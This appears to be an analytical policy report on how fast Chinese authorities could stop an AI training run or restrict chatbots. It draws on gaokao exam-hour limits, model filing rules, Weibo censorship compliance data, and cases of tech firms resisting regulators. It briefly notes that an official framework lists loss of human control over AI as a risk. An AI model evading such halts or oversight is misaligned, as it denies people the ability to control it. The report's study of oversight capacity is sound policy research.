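Websites are easy to find because they are meant to be. An official looks up the domain name, calls the hosting provider, and can check on any phone whether the page is gone. If the provider answers promptly, this could take well under an hour.

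A training run does not need a public address or an ICP filing. The chips exchange data over a private network inside the data centre, so if the training data is already there, a run could continue for days after the provider blocked all outside traffic. Officials could use a register of computing power like the one in the Pudong tender to find buildings with enough chips for a large run, but it would not show which company is training what. The cloud provider may not know either, since one customer's heavy computing looks much like another's.

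Who can stop the run depends on who owns the machines. If the AI company rents them from a cloud provider, the provider can suspend the account, probably within minutes. If the AI company has put its own chips in a rented hall, as ByteDance may do in some of the space it leases, the landlord can cut the network or the power. If the AI company owns the data centre, officials would need the company's staff or the electricity supplier to stop the run.

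Officials could use several existing tools against a training run. MIIT could threaten a cloud provider's licence, since its own guide classes model training as data centre business. Any of the main regulators could summon or phone the company's managers, and local governments can cut off electricity, as some have done to cryptocurrency miners. MIIT's threat measures do not clearly cover an ordinary training run, which is neither malicious software nor a security flaw. Officials would need another ground, such as national security, or might rely on window guidance and give no ground.

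Other tools exist only on paper or have never been seen used to stop computing jobs. There is no public example of a regulator ending a job by sending a command through an information security management system, or of police rehearsing such an order with a cloud company. There is also no sign of a remote switch that would let officials stop the chips without help from the provider's staff.

Cutting the power would be the fastest method if the company refused to help, but also the crudest. Officials would also have to disable the batteries and generators that keep a data centre running through a power failure. Every other customer in the building would lose service, and MIIT's guide lists power failure among the events that can destroy customers' data. For an order against a single company, officials would have good reason to go through its engineers first, even if that took longer.

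Stopping the training run once would not necessarily end it. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from equipment failures. With a recent copy, the company could resume on other machines and lose only the work done since that save. A lasting order would also have to cover the saved copies and any other suitable chips the company could use, and officials would need to keep checking long after the first machines stopped.

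## How fast can AI services be restricted across the industry?

China's main chatbot companies can limit a feature across the country at a set hour, at least when they know the date well in advance. They did so during the national university entrance exam, the *gaokao*, in both 2025 and 2026. No published order for these limits has come to light. Officials are also not known to have made any of the large chatbots shut down completely at short notice, so the exam limits are only weak evidence of how fast services could be restricted in an emergency.

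Limiting a chatbot takes much less work than stopping a training run. Every request to the chatbot passes through software its maker controls, so engineers can block certain requests without changing the model or switching off a server.

### Exam hours in June 2025

About 13.35 million people took the exam in 2025. Examiners ban phones from the exam halls, but a candidate with a hidden camera could send a question to someone outside, who could send back a chatbot's answer. The companies concentrated on photographs because photographing the paper is the quickest way to pass on a question.

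The restrictions varied between chatbots. Yuanbao, from Tencent, and Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot, suspended photo recognition altogether during exam hours (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photographs but would not answer questions about a test paper. Qwen's message gave the dates of the freeze as 7 to 10 June, while Doubao's said only that the picture broke the rules.

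City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) summarises tests that Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangdong newspaper, ran at the time. Doubao identified a landscape but rejected an exam question. Alibaba's Quark app closed its question-answering service but kept general image recognition. Kimi returned the same notice for every image.

| Service | Blocked in exam hours, June 2025 | Image functions that still worked in 2025 | June 2026 |
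|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | All photo recognition | None reported | Blocked a photographed mock paper |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | All image uploads | None | Some exam functions limited, details unclear |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Photographed exam questions | Other images | Blocked a photographed mock paper |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Question answering | General image recognition | No report |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Photographed exam questions | Other images | Blocked a photographed mock paper |
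| DeepSeek | Some features at set hours | Unclear | Blocked a photographed mock paper |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | No report | No report | Some exam functions limited, details unclear |

Blocking every image is simple and hard to evade, but it also affects people who want to identify a plant or translate a menu. Blocking only exam questions spares those users if the software can distinguish a test paper from other pictures, but the software still can't identify who is asking. TechSpot, a technology site, described a user who insisted that a question had nothing to do with the exam and got the same refusal from Doubao. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that the limits also affected some university students who were not taking the exam.

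### Did officials order the limits?

The best hint of an order in 2025 is a Doubao message, translated by TechSpot, that the service would suspend question answering during the exam "according to relevant requirements". The message did not identify who set the requirements. Chinese companies often use such phrases for official instructions, but the words could equally refer to a company's own policy.

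The education ministry had published rules the month before. Ding's summary of them covers schools and students, including a ban on students submitting AI-generated content as their homework or test answers. It does not mention any order for companies to disable a feature between certain hours.

On 26 May 2026, twelve days before the exam, the Sichuan outlet Red Star News asked several of the companies about limits on their AI services. Doubao's customer service said that the app would stay open but would not solve questions from photographs. A Tencent employee pointed out that Yuanbao had declined to answer exam questions the year before. Baidu's business department said it had received no notice about limits on Wenxin. An employee of iFlytek, which also makes a large language model, had no firm information but expected every large model to have some limits.

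City News Service translated Doubao's reply to mean that "official notices" had not yet arrived. The Chinese text in China Daily's *高考期间AI工具将禁用”?* (2026) says only "notice", so the customer service agent may have been waiting for word from ByteDance's own managers. Either way, the agent already knew which feature would close. A company that limits a service every June does not need a new order each year, so the lack of one in late May is little evidence of how the practice began.

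Three days later the replies were much more uniform. When state television contacted the main platforms, all of them said they would stay available but apply special controls to exam-related features, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The controls would apply only during exam hours and would not affect everyday questions. Homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict their question-answering functions.

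News reports often trace the limits to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other government bodies. *经广时评|科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！* (张, 林 and 张, 2026), a Shandong broadcaster's commentary, says the plan explicitly requires preventing AI cheating in exams. The plan is less specific than that, calling for better monitoring and emergency response to prevent fraud, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races" (excessive competition between students). It contains no instruction to switch off chatbots during exam hours, and the CAC did not sign it.

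Other official statements come closer to such an instruction but do not give one. Asia Business Daily reports that the education ministry, the CAC, the police and other agencies held a video conference on exam security in April 2026 and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. The ministry and its partners then ran a campaign before the exam, whose targets included cheating with phones, sales of cheating equipment, substitute candidates, dubious training companies and false information online. 法治日报's *【舆情热点】“AI押题”等虚假宣传滋生 舆论呼吁监管部门强化涉考网络治理* (2026), which lists these targets, does not include limits on chatbots among them. *全力防范“AI助考”违法犯罪* (林, 2026) reports that police in Guangdong promised to prevent the criminal use of large AI models to help candidates, but it mentions no demands on the companies that make the models.

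In one commentary, 张 and colleagues call the limits both an industry consensus and a joint braking effort by government and platforms. The companies had their own reasons to adopt them. A company that helped a candidate cheat would face public anger and probably a summons from regulators. The limits are also a small burden, because they last only a few hours a day and no company loses users to a rival that has closed the same feature. Getting rivals to close the same feature requires some coordination, which a regulator is well placed to provide.

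An unpublished request seems more likely than not. Competitors closed similar features during the same hours, and by late May 2026 they were describing their plans in almost the same terms. But Kimi and Doubao imposed different restrictions in 2025, which suggests that any request was general and left the method to each company. A detailed order would presumably have produced the same restrictions at both. A general request would fit the pattern of window guidance.

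### The same limits in June 2026

On 7 June 2026, the first day of the gaokao, two reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam from outside a school in Shenzhen. It was 8:30 a.m., before the first paper began. On an iPhone, Doubao displayed a notice that the function was closed to protect the fairness of the exam and would reopen after each session. On a Huawei phone, the upload failed with a message that the picture's content did not qualify (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*).

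Once the exam had started, the reporters sent the same screenshot to Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, and none solved it. 张 and colleagues also listed Kimi and Baidu's Wenxin among the services that had limited exam functions. So Baidu, which had no notice on 26 May, was taking part by 6 June, when the commentary appeared. It is unclear whether Baidu received an official notice in between.

The Shenzhen test used one screenshot on one morning, and the reporters did not measure how often the filters failed, but it does confirm that at least four companies had working limits on the first day. Nobody has published the date of any request, so we can't calculate the time from request to first effect. The companies had known the exam dates for months and had done the same a year earlier, so an engineer could have written and tested the filter without rushing.

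### What the limits left open

*大厂AI，激战高考* (王, 2026) reports that text conversations continued as normal in June 2026 and that the apps still recognised scenery and food in photos. An accomplice outside the exam hall could therefore have typed out a question instead of photographing it, unless the service also filtered text. Typing would be slow for a geometry problem with a diagram but easy for an essay title. The limits made cheating less convenient, but the ban on phones and the signal jammers at exam sites did most to prevent it.

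The published tests all concern consumer apps. It is unconfirmed whether the companies also restricted their APIs, which let other firms build products on their models. A cloud provider could apply the same filter there, but the filter would also disrupt customers who process photographed documents for unrelated reasons. The homework apps' own restrictions would have closed one obvious gap, regardless of which company's model they used.

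Open-weight models are harder to restrict because the developer has published their trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models. A person running a copy on a suitable computer doesn't need the developer's app, and the developer can't disable features in that copy. No report of the exam limits mentions open-weight models. To restrict them, officials would have had to find and contact each operator separately.

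The exam was also a commercial opportunity for the companies that imposed the limits. 王 describes Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu promoting AI services for revision and for choosing universities, and expects ByteDance to do the same once the results are out. The companies closed one feature for a few hours during a season when they were competing hard for students' attention, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order that threatened a main source of revenue.

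### Rules with a starting date

Officials can also change a whole industry by publishing a rule and giving companies time to prepare. For example, the CAC and three other agencies published a rule on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and it took effect about five and a half months later, on 1 September. It requires both a notice that people can see or hear and a label in the file's metadata that software can read.

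Companies that generate content have the easier task, because they know when a picture came from their own model and can label it automatically. Social media platforms have to look for labels on files that users made elsewhere. Taking a screenshot of a picture may remove its hidden label, and the platform then has to guess from the content whether it was made with AI. The rule also requires app stores to ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and to check how they label it.

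The rule took effect on 1 September 2025, but it therefore did not bring full compliance at once. An app can label its own pictures from the first day while unlabelled pictures continue to circulate on every large platform. The share of AI-generated content that has carried the required labels since that date is unconfirmed.

Newer rules led companies to withdraw a feature completely. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had let users create their own AI agents, such as a tutor with a name and personality or a companion for role-playing. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that both companies decided to close these features before government rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. ByteDance planned to switch off Doubao's feature that day and leave users' old chats readable for a time, but the data would be unrecoverable after 15 October.

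Full compliance would therefore come three months after the first effect, though the delay also gave users time to read their old chats. It is unclear whether the rules left the companies any practical way to keep the feature. The companies may have decided that checking millions of user-made characters would cost more than the feature earned.

### Permission before release

Officials have more influence over a chatbot before its public release than after it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers any general chatbot open to the Chinese public. The company submits documents and test results to the provincial cyberspace office, and the CAC publishes the names of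 services that have completed the filing.

"Filing" works more like getting a licence than sending in a form, because a company can't lawfully open its service until officials accept the filing. Baidu, for example, introduced its first chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the new measures had taken effect and officials had approved it. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 filed services.

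Filing lets officials delay a service before anyone relies on it, whereas shutting it down later could take a tool away from millions of users. The company has already paid for the model but earns nothing from it during the delay, so it has a strong incentive to answer officials' questions quickly and accept changes it might otherwise dispute.

The process partly covers business interfaces. A company that builds a public app on another firm's filed model goes through a simpler registration with its local cyberspace office, so officials have a record of who offers the app and which model it uses. But the measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a powerful model and run it internally for months without a filing, and officials would need other grounds to intervene.

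### Campaigns against AI apps

The CAC can pursue services after launch if they skipped the filing or broke other rules. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. The targets included unfiled services, tools that produce fake nude pictures, and software that copies a person's face or voice without consent. In June the CAC reported that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini programs and agents, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content.

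These totals are large, but they do not show how fast an order takes effect, because the CAC did not publish order and removal dates for each product. Its phrase "dealt with" can cover a warning, a correction or a permanent removal. The totals also combine products of very different sizes. Removing 3,500 small face-swapping tools would be less impressive than a single restriction on Doubao, because such tools have few users to complain and no lawyers to negotiate.

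Officials probably went through the app stores, as they did with Didi, and asked messaging platforms to disable mini programs. To restrict an AI app that runs in a web browser, they would have to go to its hosting provider instead.

### Stopping an AI system in an emergency

Chinese policy on AI emergencies combines binding duties on content with broader advice on loss of control. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. This gives them legal grounds to close a chatbot, but only in response to a breach, and the measures set no deadline for closing it.

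The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, addresses dangerous systems more directly. It lists loss of human control among the risks of AI and recommends that people remain able to supervise systems and intervene. The framework is not legally binding, but regulators could later write parts of it into binding standards or ask companies about it during a filing.

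The "AI + Education" plan of April 2026 is newer and covers only one sector. It calls for better assessment and filing of AI, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It does not say who could order a system stopped, how the order would reach the company or how soon the company must act. It assigns most of the work to government departments, local authorities and schools.

The Cybersecurity Law and the Emergency Response Law give officials general powers that partly fill the gap, but neither provides a tested procedure for halting a particular model.

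An emergency halt would differ from the exam limits in nearly every practical way. The right-hand column is inference, because there is no known example of such a halt.

| | Exam limit | Unplanned halt of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Months | Perhaps minutes |
| What changes | A filter on certain requests | Every running copy of the model |
| Who is affected | People who photograph exam questions | All users, and businesses that depend on the model |
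| Chance to test first | Yes | Only if the company holds drills |
| How it ends | At the end of each session | When officials and the company agree that it is safe |

When a chatbot runs entirely on its maker's servers, engineers could still close public access within minutes if a manager with enough authority told them to. But the model might continue to serve business customers through a separate interface, or run on another company's cloud under a contract. The maker would have to find and stop each of these services, and it could not stop open-weight copies that other people had downloaded.

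Deciding to restrict an AI service might take longer than carrying out the restriction. Shan (2026), in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, cites Xie Yongjiang, a Beijing scholar of internet law, who argued that blocking answers during the exam was justified because AI could magnify even the smallest loophole. Few people would object to a block that lasts a few hours in June. Halting a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users on an ordinary working day would require far stronger evidence, and officials might have to get it from the company whose service they were about to halt.

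## How often do platforms disobey orders to remove content?

Weibo, the microblogging site, disobeyed about one in six government directives in the early 2010s. Content removal is the only area where a researcher has counted how often a Chinese platform obeyed orders. No similar count exists for limits on chatbots during exams or for orders to data centres.

### The leaked logs

Blake Miller's *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (2018) puts the share of disobeyed directives at 16 per cent. Miller used censorship logs that a former Weibo employee leaked to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, which made them available to researchers. According to CPJ's *The business of censorship*, the logs run to several hundred pages and cover most of the censorship department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Each document contains the instructions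 for one 10-hour day shift or 14-hour night shift.

The logs contain 8,427 entries. Many are managers' own decisions, work guidelines or notes on staff duties, so the 16 per cent is a share of the government's directives, not of all entries. Miller built his dataset by annotating the logs, which record both what officials wanted and what managers told their staff to do, so a reader can compare the two.

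If officials wanted a topic removed and managers only stopped users from sharing posts about it, one coder might call that disobedience and another partial compliance. They could disagree about delays too. Weibo may also have sometimes persuaded an agency by phone to soften an order. A lenient instruction in the log would then look like disobedience when it was not. The figure is good evidence that Weibo disobeyed often, but a different coder could well have arrived at 10 or 25 per cent.

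The logs are probably genuine, though Weibo's parent company, Sina, declined to verify them. The former employee told CPJ in the interview *Read and delete* that he left Sina in 2013, so someone else presumably supplied the entries for 2014. CPJ could not verify his account of the department.

### From an agency to a censor's screen

Agencies sent Weibo orders through a government relations specialist at Sina, using channels such as the messaging apps WeChat and QQ. The former employee told CPJ that most of the orders were "clear, direct and urgent" and specified the accounts to remove or the posts to delete. The specialist also brought back much vaguer guidelines from government meetings.

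The specialist passed the orders to the censorship department's managers, about ten people in Beijing, who wrote the instructions for the rank-and-file censors in Tianjin. There were about 150 of these censors at the peak in 2012 and 2013. Software scanned each post first and flagged those with sensitive words. The censors reviewed about 3 million of the roughly 100 million posts that users wrote each day, or about 3 per cent.

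Managers had a good deal of freedom in how they carried out an order. They could have a post deleted, hide it from everyone except its author, or stop other users from sharing it. CPJ found that they avoided harsher measures when milder ones were enough to limit the spread of news.

Weibo's managers changed their instructions to censors several times during a newspaper dispute in January 2013. Journalists at Southern Weekly, a newspaper in Guangdong, accused the province's propaganda chief of rewriting their new year editorial, and many Weibo users took their side. On 3 January managers told the censors to remove attacks on the propaganda chief and calls for his resignation, but to leave "ordinary negative posts" alone. The next day they added that Weibo should not be stricter than Tencent. On 7 January they told staff to hide extreme posts but "do not overkill". On 9 January, after a Beijing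 newspaper publisher had threatened to resign over a related order, they wanted news of the threat "completely killed".

The managers allowed much less leeway on matters the police cared about. After an armed attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, the managers told staff to censor criticism of the police and of ethnic policy "resolutely", and warned them that the police were watching.

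A separate Weibo team in Tianjin looked for posts that the company's other censors had missed. Weibo also sent the Beijing police a collection of censored posts, known inside the company as the "big form", and the police sometimes replied with orders for further deletions. The form covered only posts Weibo had removed, so officials had to read the site themselves to find out what it had left up.

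### Competition with Tencent

Miller attributes Weibo's disobedience to fear of censoring more strictly than Tencent, which ran a rival microblog. A site that depends on discussion loses users when it deletes their posts, and Weibo's users could move to Tencent. Several entries in the logs indicate that Tencent received the same directives and also delayed or disobeyed some of them when this gave it an advantage.

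Competition sometimes favoured stricter platforms. During the Xinjiang riots of 2009, officials closed microblogs that were too slow to censor, including Fanfou, which stayed shut for 16 months. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu writes in *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (2026) that Weibo overtook Fanfou and other early rivals because it followed the rules better. A platform could therefore lose users if it was stricter than its competitors, or lose its business if it was much laxer. The instruction to match Tencent was a sensible way to avoid both risks.

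Miller describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the government delegates work to a company that has different interests and is hard to supervise. He found that the problem was worse because so many agencies gave orders. The former employee told CPJ that the CAC had the highest authority over internet companies, but that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order Weibo to remove posts. To test the effect, Miller retrieved censored content from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts and measured how well the company's censors had performed across a range of events. This allowed him to check the managers' notes against what happened on the site.

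Platforms might comply less when several agencies give them orders than when only one does. A company with more orders than it can handle will prioritize those from the agency that can shut it down. A minor ministry has less to threaten the company with and may not know whether other platforms have complied.

*Delegated Censorship* (Sun and Zhao 2022) argues instead that some criticism survives on Chinese platforms because the state knowingly tolerates it. Officials may, for example, want to learn what people are angry about. This is a better explanation for posts that Weibo was never ordered to remove than for directives that platforms ignored. But the two explanations can both be true, since officials who don't care much about an order are unlikely to punish a company for neglecting it.

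### A censor who stopped deleting

An order could also fail after managers accepted it. For four months in 2013, Liu Lipeng, a Weibo censor in Tianjin, deleted almost nothing. He let three or four thousand flagged posts accumulate and then approved them all with one click, according to *Me and My Censor*, an essay by the novelist Murong Xuecun in Made in China Journal. He also quietly restored accounts that the company had frozen.

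Weibo's software automatically blocked posts with the most sensitive phrases, so the posts Liu Lipeng released mostly contained milder words, such as "freedom" or "government", that a person had to review. There is no sign that the checking team noticed. He thought dismissal was the worst that could happen, and he had already decided to resign.

In May 2013 Murong, who had almost four million followers, posted a complaint about the closure of a friend's account, and Weibo cancelled his own account within 20 minutes. Liu Lipeng considered restoring Murong's account but concluded that the order had come from too high up for the change to go unnoticed. Instead, he leaked screenshots of Weibo's internal records, from which Murong identified the official behind the order as Peng Bo, who had just risen to vice-ministerial rank.

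The essay relies on the memories of two men who both opposed the system, and one censor's conduct does not show how common such sabotage was. Most of his colleagues seem to have done as they were told. But Miller's 16 per cent would not include such failures, because the managers' notes would show that Weibo had obeyed.

### Minutes, hours and days

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how fast Weibo removed posts. They began with 25 users who wrote about sensitive topics, then added people whom those users often reposted and who had also had more than five posts deleted, for a total of 3,567. From 20 July to 8 September 2012, their software checked each account about once a minute and collected 2.38 million posts.

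When a post vanished, the software requested it again. If Weibo returned "permission denied", the researchers counted the post as censored, because users could not produce that message themselves. By this measure, Weibo had censored 4.5 per cent of the posts. Another 8.3 per cent returned "post does not exist", which could mean either censorship or deletion by the author.

| Time since posting | Share of deletions completed |
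|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | almost 30% |
| 1 hour | about 40% |
| 24 hours | about 90% |

Weibo posts were most likely to disappear five to ten minutes after posting, but some lasted a month or more. An internal Sina notice quoted in CPJ's *Challenged in China* required staff to delete harmful information within five minutes. If the five minutes ran from the time of posting, Weibo missed this target for at least 95 per cent of the deletions that the researchers observed. Its overall performance was better, because the figures leave out posts that the software blocked before anyone could read them.

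The sample consists of users whom Weibo already censored heavily. Those who lost more posts also tended to lose them sooner, so ordinary users' posts may have lasted longer. The project's first report, *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012), found that about 4 per cent of posts disappeared in a slightly earlier version of the group. *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014) cites a random sample in which 16.25 per cent of messages had disappeared. That figure is a share of posts, and its similarity to Miller's 16 per cent is a coincidence.

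All these times run from the moment of posting, and many deletions probably followed a standing list of banned words rather than a new order. Other results in the 2013 study come closer to measuring how quickly Weibo carried out orders. For the main censored topic of each day, the researchers estimated the time between the first post by a user in their sample and the start of heavy deletion. The shortest time was 47 minutes, for a sex scandal. This was apparently the scandal over photographs said to show officials in Lujiang County. Yi-Ling Liu quotes a directive in which the authorities told all platforms to remove those photographs quickly. The longest time was 22 days, for a story about factories in Dalian that processed corpses. Weibo may have begun deleting some topics before any directive arrived, so these times do not measure obedience alone.

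Once someone had decided what to remove, Weibo could remove it quickly. On 27 July 2012, 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people", a reference to the death toll from floods in Beijing, disappeared between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m. They came from different users and were two to five days old. Zhu and colleagues say the only plausible explanation is that Weibo searched for the phrase and deleted every match.

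The researchers also calculated that Weibo would have needed 1,400 people working at once, or 4,200 across three shifts, to read every post at 50 posts a minute each. Yi-Ling Liu reports that Weibo's censors did work at that speed, processing about 3,000 posts an hour each. With only about 150 censors, the company depended on software to decide which posts a censor should review.

### What has changed since 2014

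Weibo's managers had planned to let computers make more complex decisions, but dropped the idea because people were cheaper. Language models can now judge the meaning of a post at very low cost, which changes the economics. Talgatova (2026), in a review of research on information control, names algorithmic content moderation among the developments that scholars need to keep up with. Automated review should make cases like Liu Lipeng's rarer, since fewer posts depend on one person's conscience. It does little to reduce the competitive pressure to be lenient, because the managers who once told censors not to be stricter than Tencent can set the software to the same standard.

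Users have also become more careful. In 2013 a new ruling allowed courts to convict people of defamation if others reposted their false claims more than 500 times. The former employee told CPJ that the number of original posts dropped rapidly afterwards. Weibo therefore had less to remove, which would have made removal orders easier to obey.

The state has also gained more influence over the company. In 2020, a state-backed investor bought the golden share, which carries a veto over content. The maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content rose twentyfold in January 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

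Regulators have nevertheless continued to find fault with Weibo. In January 2018 Beijing's internet regulator said the company had broken the rules and had let users post content with the wrong political orientation, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. In December 2021 the CAC fined it 3 million yuan for repeatedly publishing illegal information. Beijing's regulator had already penalised it 44 times in the year to November, for a total of 14.3 million yuan, according to Reuters' *Weibo fined by Chinese regulator for publishing illegal information* (2021). The average penalty was 325,000 yuan, which a company of Weibo's size could easily afford.

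The December fine came weeks after the tennis player Peng Shuai, in a Weibo post, accused a former vice-premier of sexual assault. The post was gone within minutes, but the accusation spread around the world, Xinmei Shen reported in the South China Morning Post. The CAC did not link the fine to her post. In September 2025 regulators issued more warnings, to Weibo and another platform over their rankings, and set a deadline for corrections. Weibo accepted the criticism and formed a task force, according to China Daily (2025).

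These penalties are a poor substitute for Miller's count, because a regulator can fine a platform for a post that nobody had ordered it to remove, and 44 penalties mean little without the number of orders Weibo received that year. Companies also censor more than they need to. Around the party congress of 2017, WeChat blocked neutral and even potentially positive references to government policy. The heavier penalties and the state's veto have probably reduced open disobedience at Weibo since 2014, but the size of the reduction is unconfirmed.

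### From posts to servers

Miller's figure is evidence that a large private firm can disobey a substantial minority of its orders for years, even while the police review its work. It can't be used to estimate how likely Alibaba or Huawei would be to refuse an order to shut down a customer's servers. Weibo received a constant stream of directives, and ignoring one seldom attracted attention. An order to a cloud company is more likely to name a particular customer or machine, and officials would soon find out if a public website was still online.

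The count also gives every directive the same weight, so a minor ministry's request to remove an article counts as much as a police order after an armed attack. Weibo's managers clearly took more care over the police order, so Weibo probably disobeyed fewer than 16 per cent of its most serious orders. Those are the orders most like an order to stop a major computing service.

Competition could affect cloud companies much as it affected Weibo. Customers have a reason to leave a provider that suspends them more readily than its rivals would. That risk hardly matters when an order concerns one small website, but a provider has good reason to protect an AI company that rents thousands of chips. The provider would want to know whether other cloud companies had received the same order, as Weibo's managers wanted to know about Tencent. Cloud companies also answer to several agencies and, like Weibo,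 have reason to attend first to whichever can hurt them most.

Skill matters more in removing content from servers than in deleting posts. A censor could delete a post in a second, so when one stayed up, usually nobody had noticed it or somebody had chosen to leave it. A cloud company that intended to obey could still overlook a backup or a second account, and a count of disobeyed orders would not include that failure.

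## When have firms delayed or resisted orders that would cost them business?

Weibo disobeyed many orders to remove posts, even though deleting a post costs a platform very little. Companies have more reason to resist orders that affect how they make money, such as those about foreign chips. Large Chinese technology firms have stalled on several such orders or done only part of what officials asked. Open defiance is much rarer, and the best-known case dates from January 2015. More recently, the AI company Manus moved abroad and sold itself to an American buyer, but Chinese officials had the sale reversed.

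### Alibaba and the counterfeits

In January 2015 the State Administration for Industry and Commerce (SAIC), then the main market regulator, tested goods bought on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and found that only 37.25 per cent were genuine, according to Asia IP. Taobao objected to the sampling and the test standards, and complained that SAIC had published the results before giving Taobao a chance to appeal. SAIC replied the same day that it had followed the law, according to Beijing Review (2015).

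On 28 January SAIC published a much harsher white paper, in which it accused Alibaba of letting illegal business flourish on its sites and urged its executives to overcome their arrogance. CECC, a commission of US legislators and officials that monitors China, says SAIC based the paper on a meeting between officials and the company on 16 July 2014. SAIC said it had held the paper back to avoid disturbing Alibaba's share sale in New York, which raised $25 billion two months after the meeting.

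Taobao announced the same day that it would file a complaint against Liu Hongliang, the SAIC official in charge of online markets. The next day Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, Joe Tsai, called the paper flawed. He said the company first saw it when it was published and had never asked for its release to be delayed, according to Reuters' *Alibaba says SAIC report flawed, preparing formal complaint* (2015). Alibaba had a legal reason to insist on this, because investors can sue a company that hides a regulator's warning before a share sale.

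SAIC deleted the white paper the day it appeared. On 30 January the agency backtracked on the paper's contents, and its head met Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma, to discuss fake goods. Both took a conciliatory tone, according to Reuters' *Alibaba meets with China regulator, controversial report retracted* (2015).

Alibaba won the argument over the document within days, but SAIC kept demanding that the company police its sellers. In August 2016 the agency's head, Zhang Mao, said he had warned Ma that he was "not in a lawless land". Fortune (2016) reported that Zhang praised Alibaba for spending more than $160 million on fighting counterfeits but said many issues remained unresolved. The case shows a company publicly attacking a regulator's findings and methods, but not refusing to carry out a specific order.

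Alibaba behaved very differently when SAIC's successor fined it in April 2021. The company publicly accepted the penalty and promised to comply.

### Loan records for a state-backed credit bureau

The central bank launched Baihang Credit in 2018 to build a national record of consumer borrowing outside the banks. An industry association took 36 per cent of the shares, and eight private companies took 8 per cent each, including subsidiaries of Ant and Tencent. The eight also lost the right to run personal credit services on their own, according to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018). Officials were thus asking Ant and Tencent to give up a business and supply data to Baihang, which was replacing it.

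In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that both groups were refusing to hand over customers' loan data. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the project, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A Baihang employee told the newspaper that the bureau wanted names, identity numbers, phone numbers, and borrowing and repayment records. PYMNTS reported that more than 700 other companies were already supplying information.

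A Baihang executive gave a milder account to a Chinese newspaper, saying that the bureau was discussing data-sharing with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and had settled on some types of product, according to China Banking News. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can negotiate for years over the format, price and scope of data without refusing to share it. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent is known to have refused publicly.

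Pressure grew after officials halted Ant's share sale in November 2020. Regulators planned to make internet platforms share their credit data, and one senior regulator complained to reporters that small banks relied heavily on Ant's data, according to Daily Sabah. In September 2021 Ant began sending records from Huabei, its virtual credit card, to the central bank's own credit database. This gave officials some of the data they wanted without going through Baihang.

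The central bank later ordered more than a dozen companies, including Tencent and Meituan, to share users' data with Baihang and a second bureau, Pudao, by early December. The order went far beyond loan data, covering information that ranged from shopping records to travel history. Some of the companies resisted, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*, which relies on the Financial Times. The central bank had also tried to stop platforms from selling data directly to banks. A source close to the central bank told China Banking News that the sales continued because the two bureaus charged more.

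Caixin Global (2024) reported that by June 2024 Baihang was reorganising its ownership, partly because of technical problems and partly because its shareholders had not supported it enough. A state-owned company, Shenzhen Investment Holdings, was to become the largest shareholder with 35 per cent, and Ant was considering passing its 8 per cent to Tencent. Six years after the launch, the central bank had still not got what it expected from the companies it had made part-owners. How much of their loan data Ant and Tencent now supply to Baihang is unconfirmed.

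### Links between rival apps

For years Tencent kept its customers away from rivals by stopping WeChat users from opening links to Alibaba's Taobao and ByteDance's Douyin. To show a friend a product on Taobao, a user had to send a coded line of text, which the friend pasted into the Taobao app. Alibaba kept its own customers away from Tencent by not accepting Tencent's payment service on its main shopping sites.

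At a meeting on 9 September 2021, MIIT told the main platforms to stop blocking one another's links. The newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported a deadline of 17 September. The ministry confirmed the policy at a press conference on 13 September.

Tencent acted on the last day, letting WeChat users who installed the latest version open outside links in one-to-one chats. It opened group chats, where a seller can reach hundreds of people at once, later, and in late November it was still only testing shopping links there. Several of Alibaba's smaller services, including its food delivery app, began accepting WeChat Pay that September, but Taobao did not until September 2024.

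| What officials wanted opened | First change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside links in WeChat chats between two people | 17 September 2021 | Wider access from late November 2021 |
| Shopping links in WeChat group chats | Trial from late November 2021 | Current extent unconfirmed |
| WeChat Pay on Alibaba's services (related, not part of the reported deadline) | Smaller apps, September 2021 | Taobao, September 2024 |

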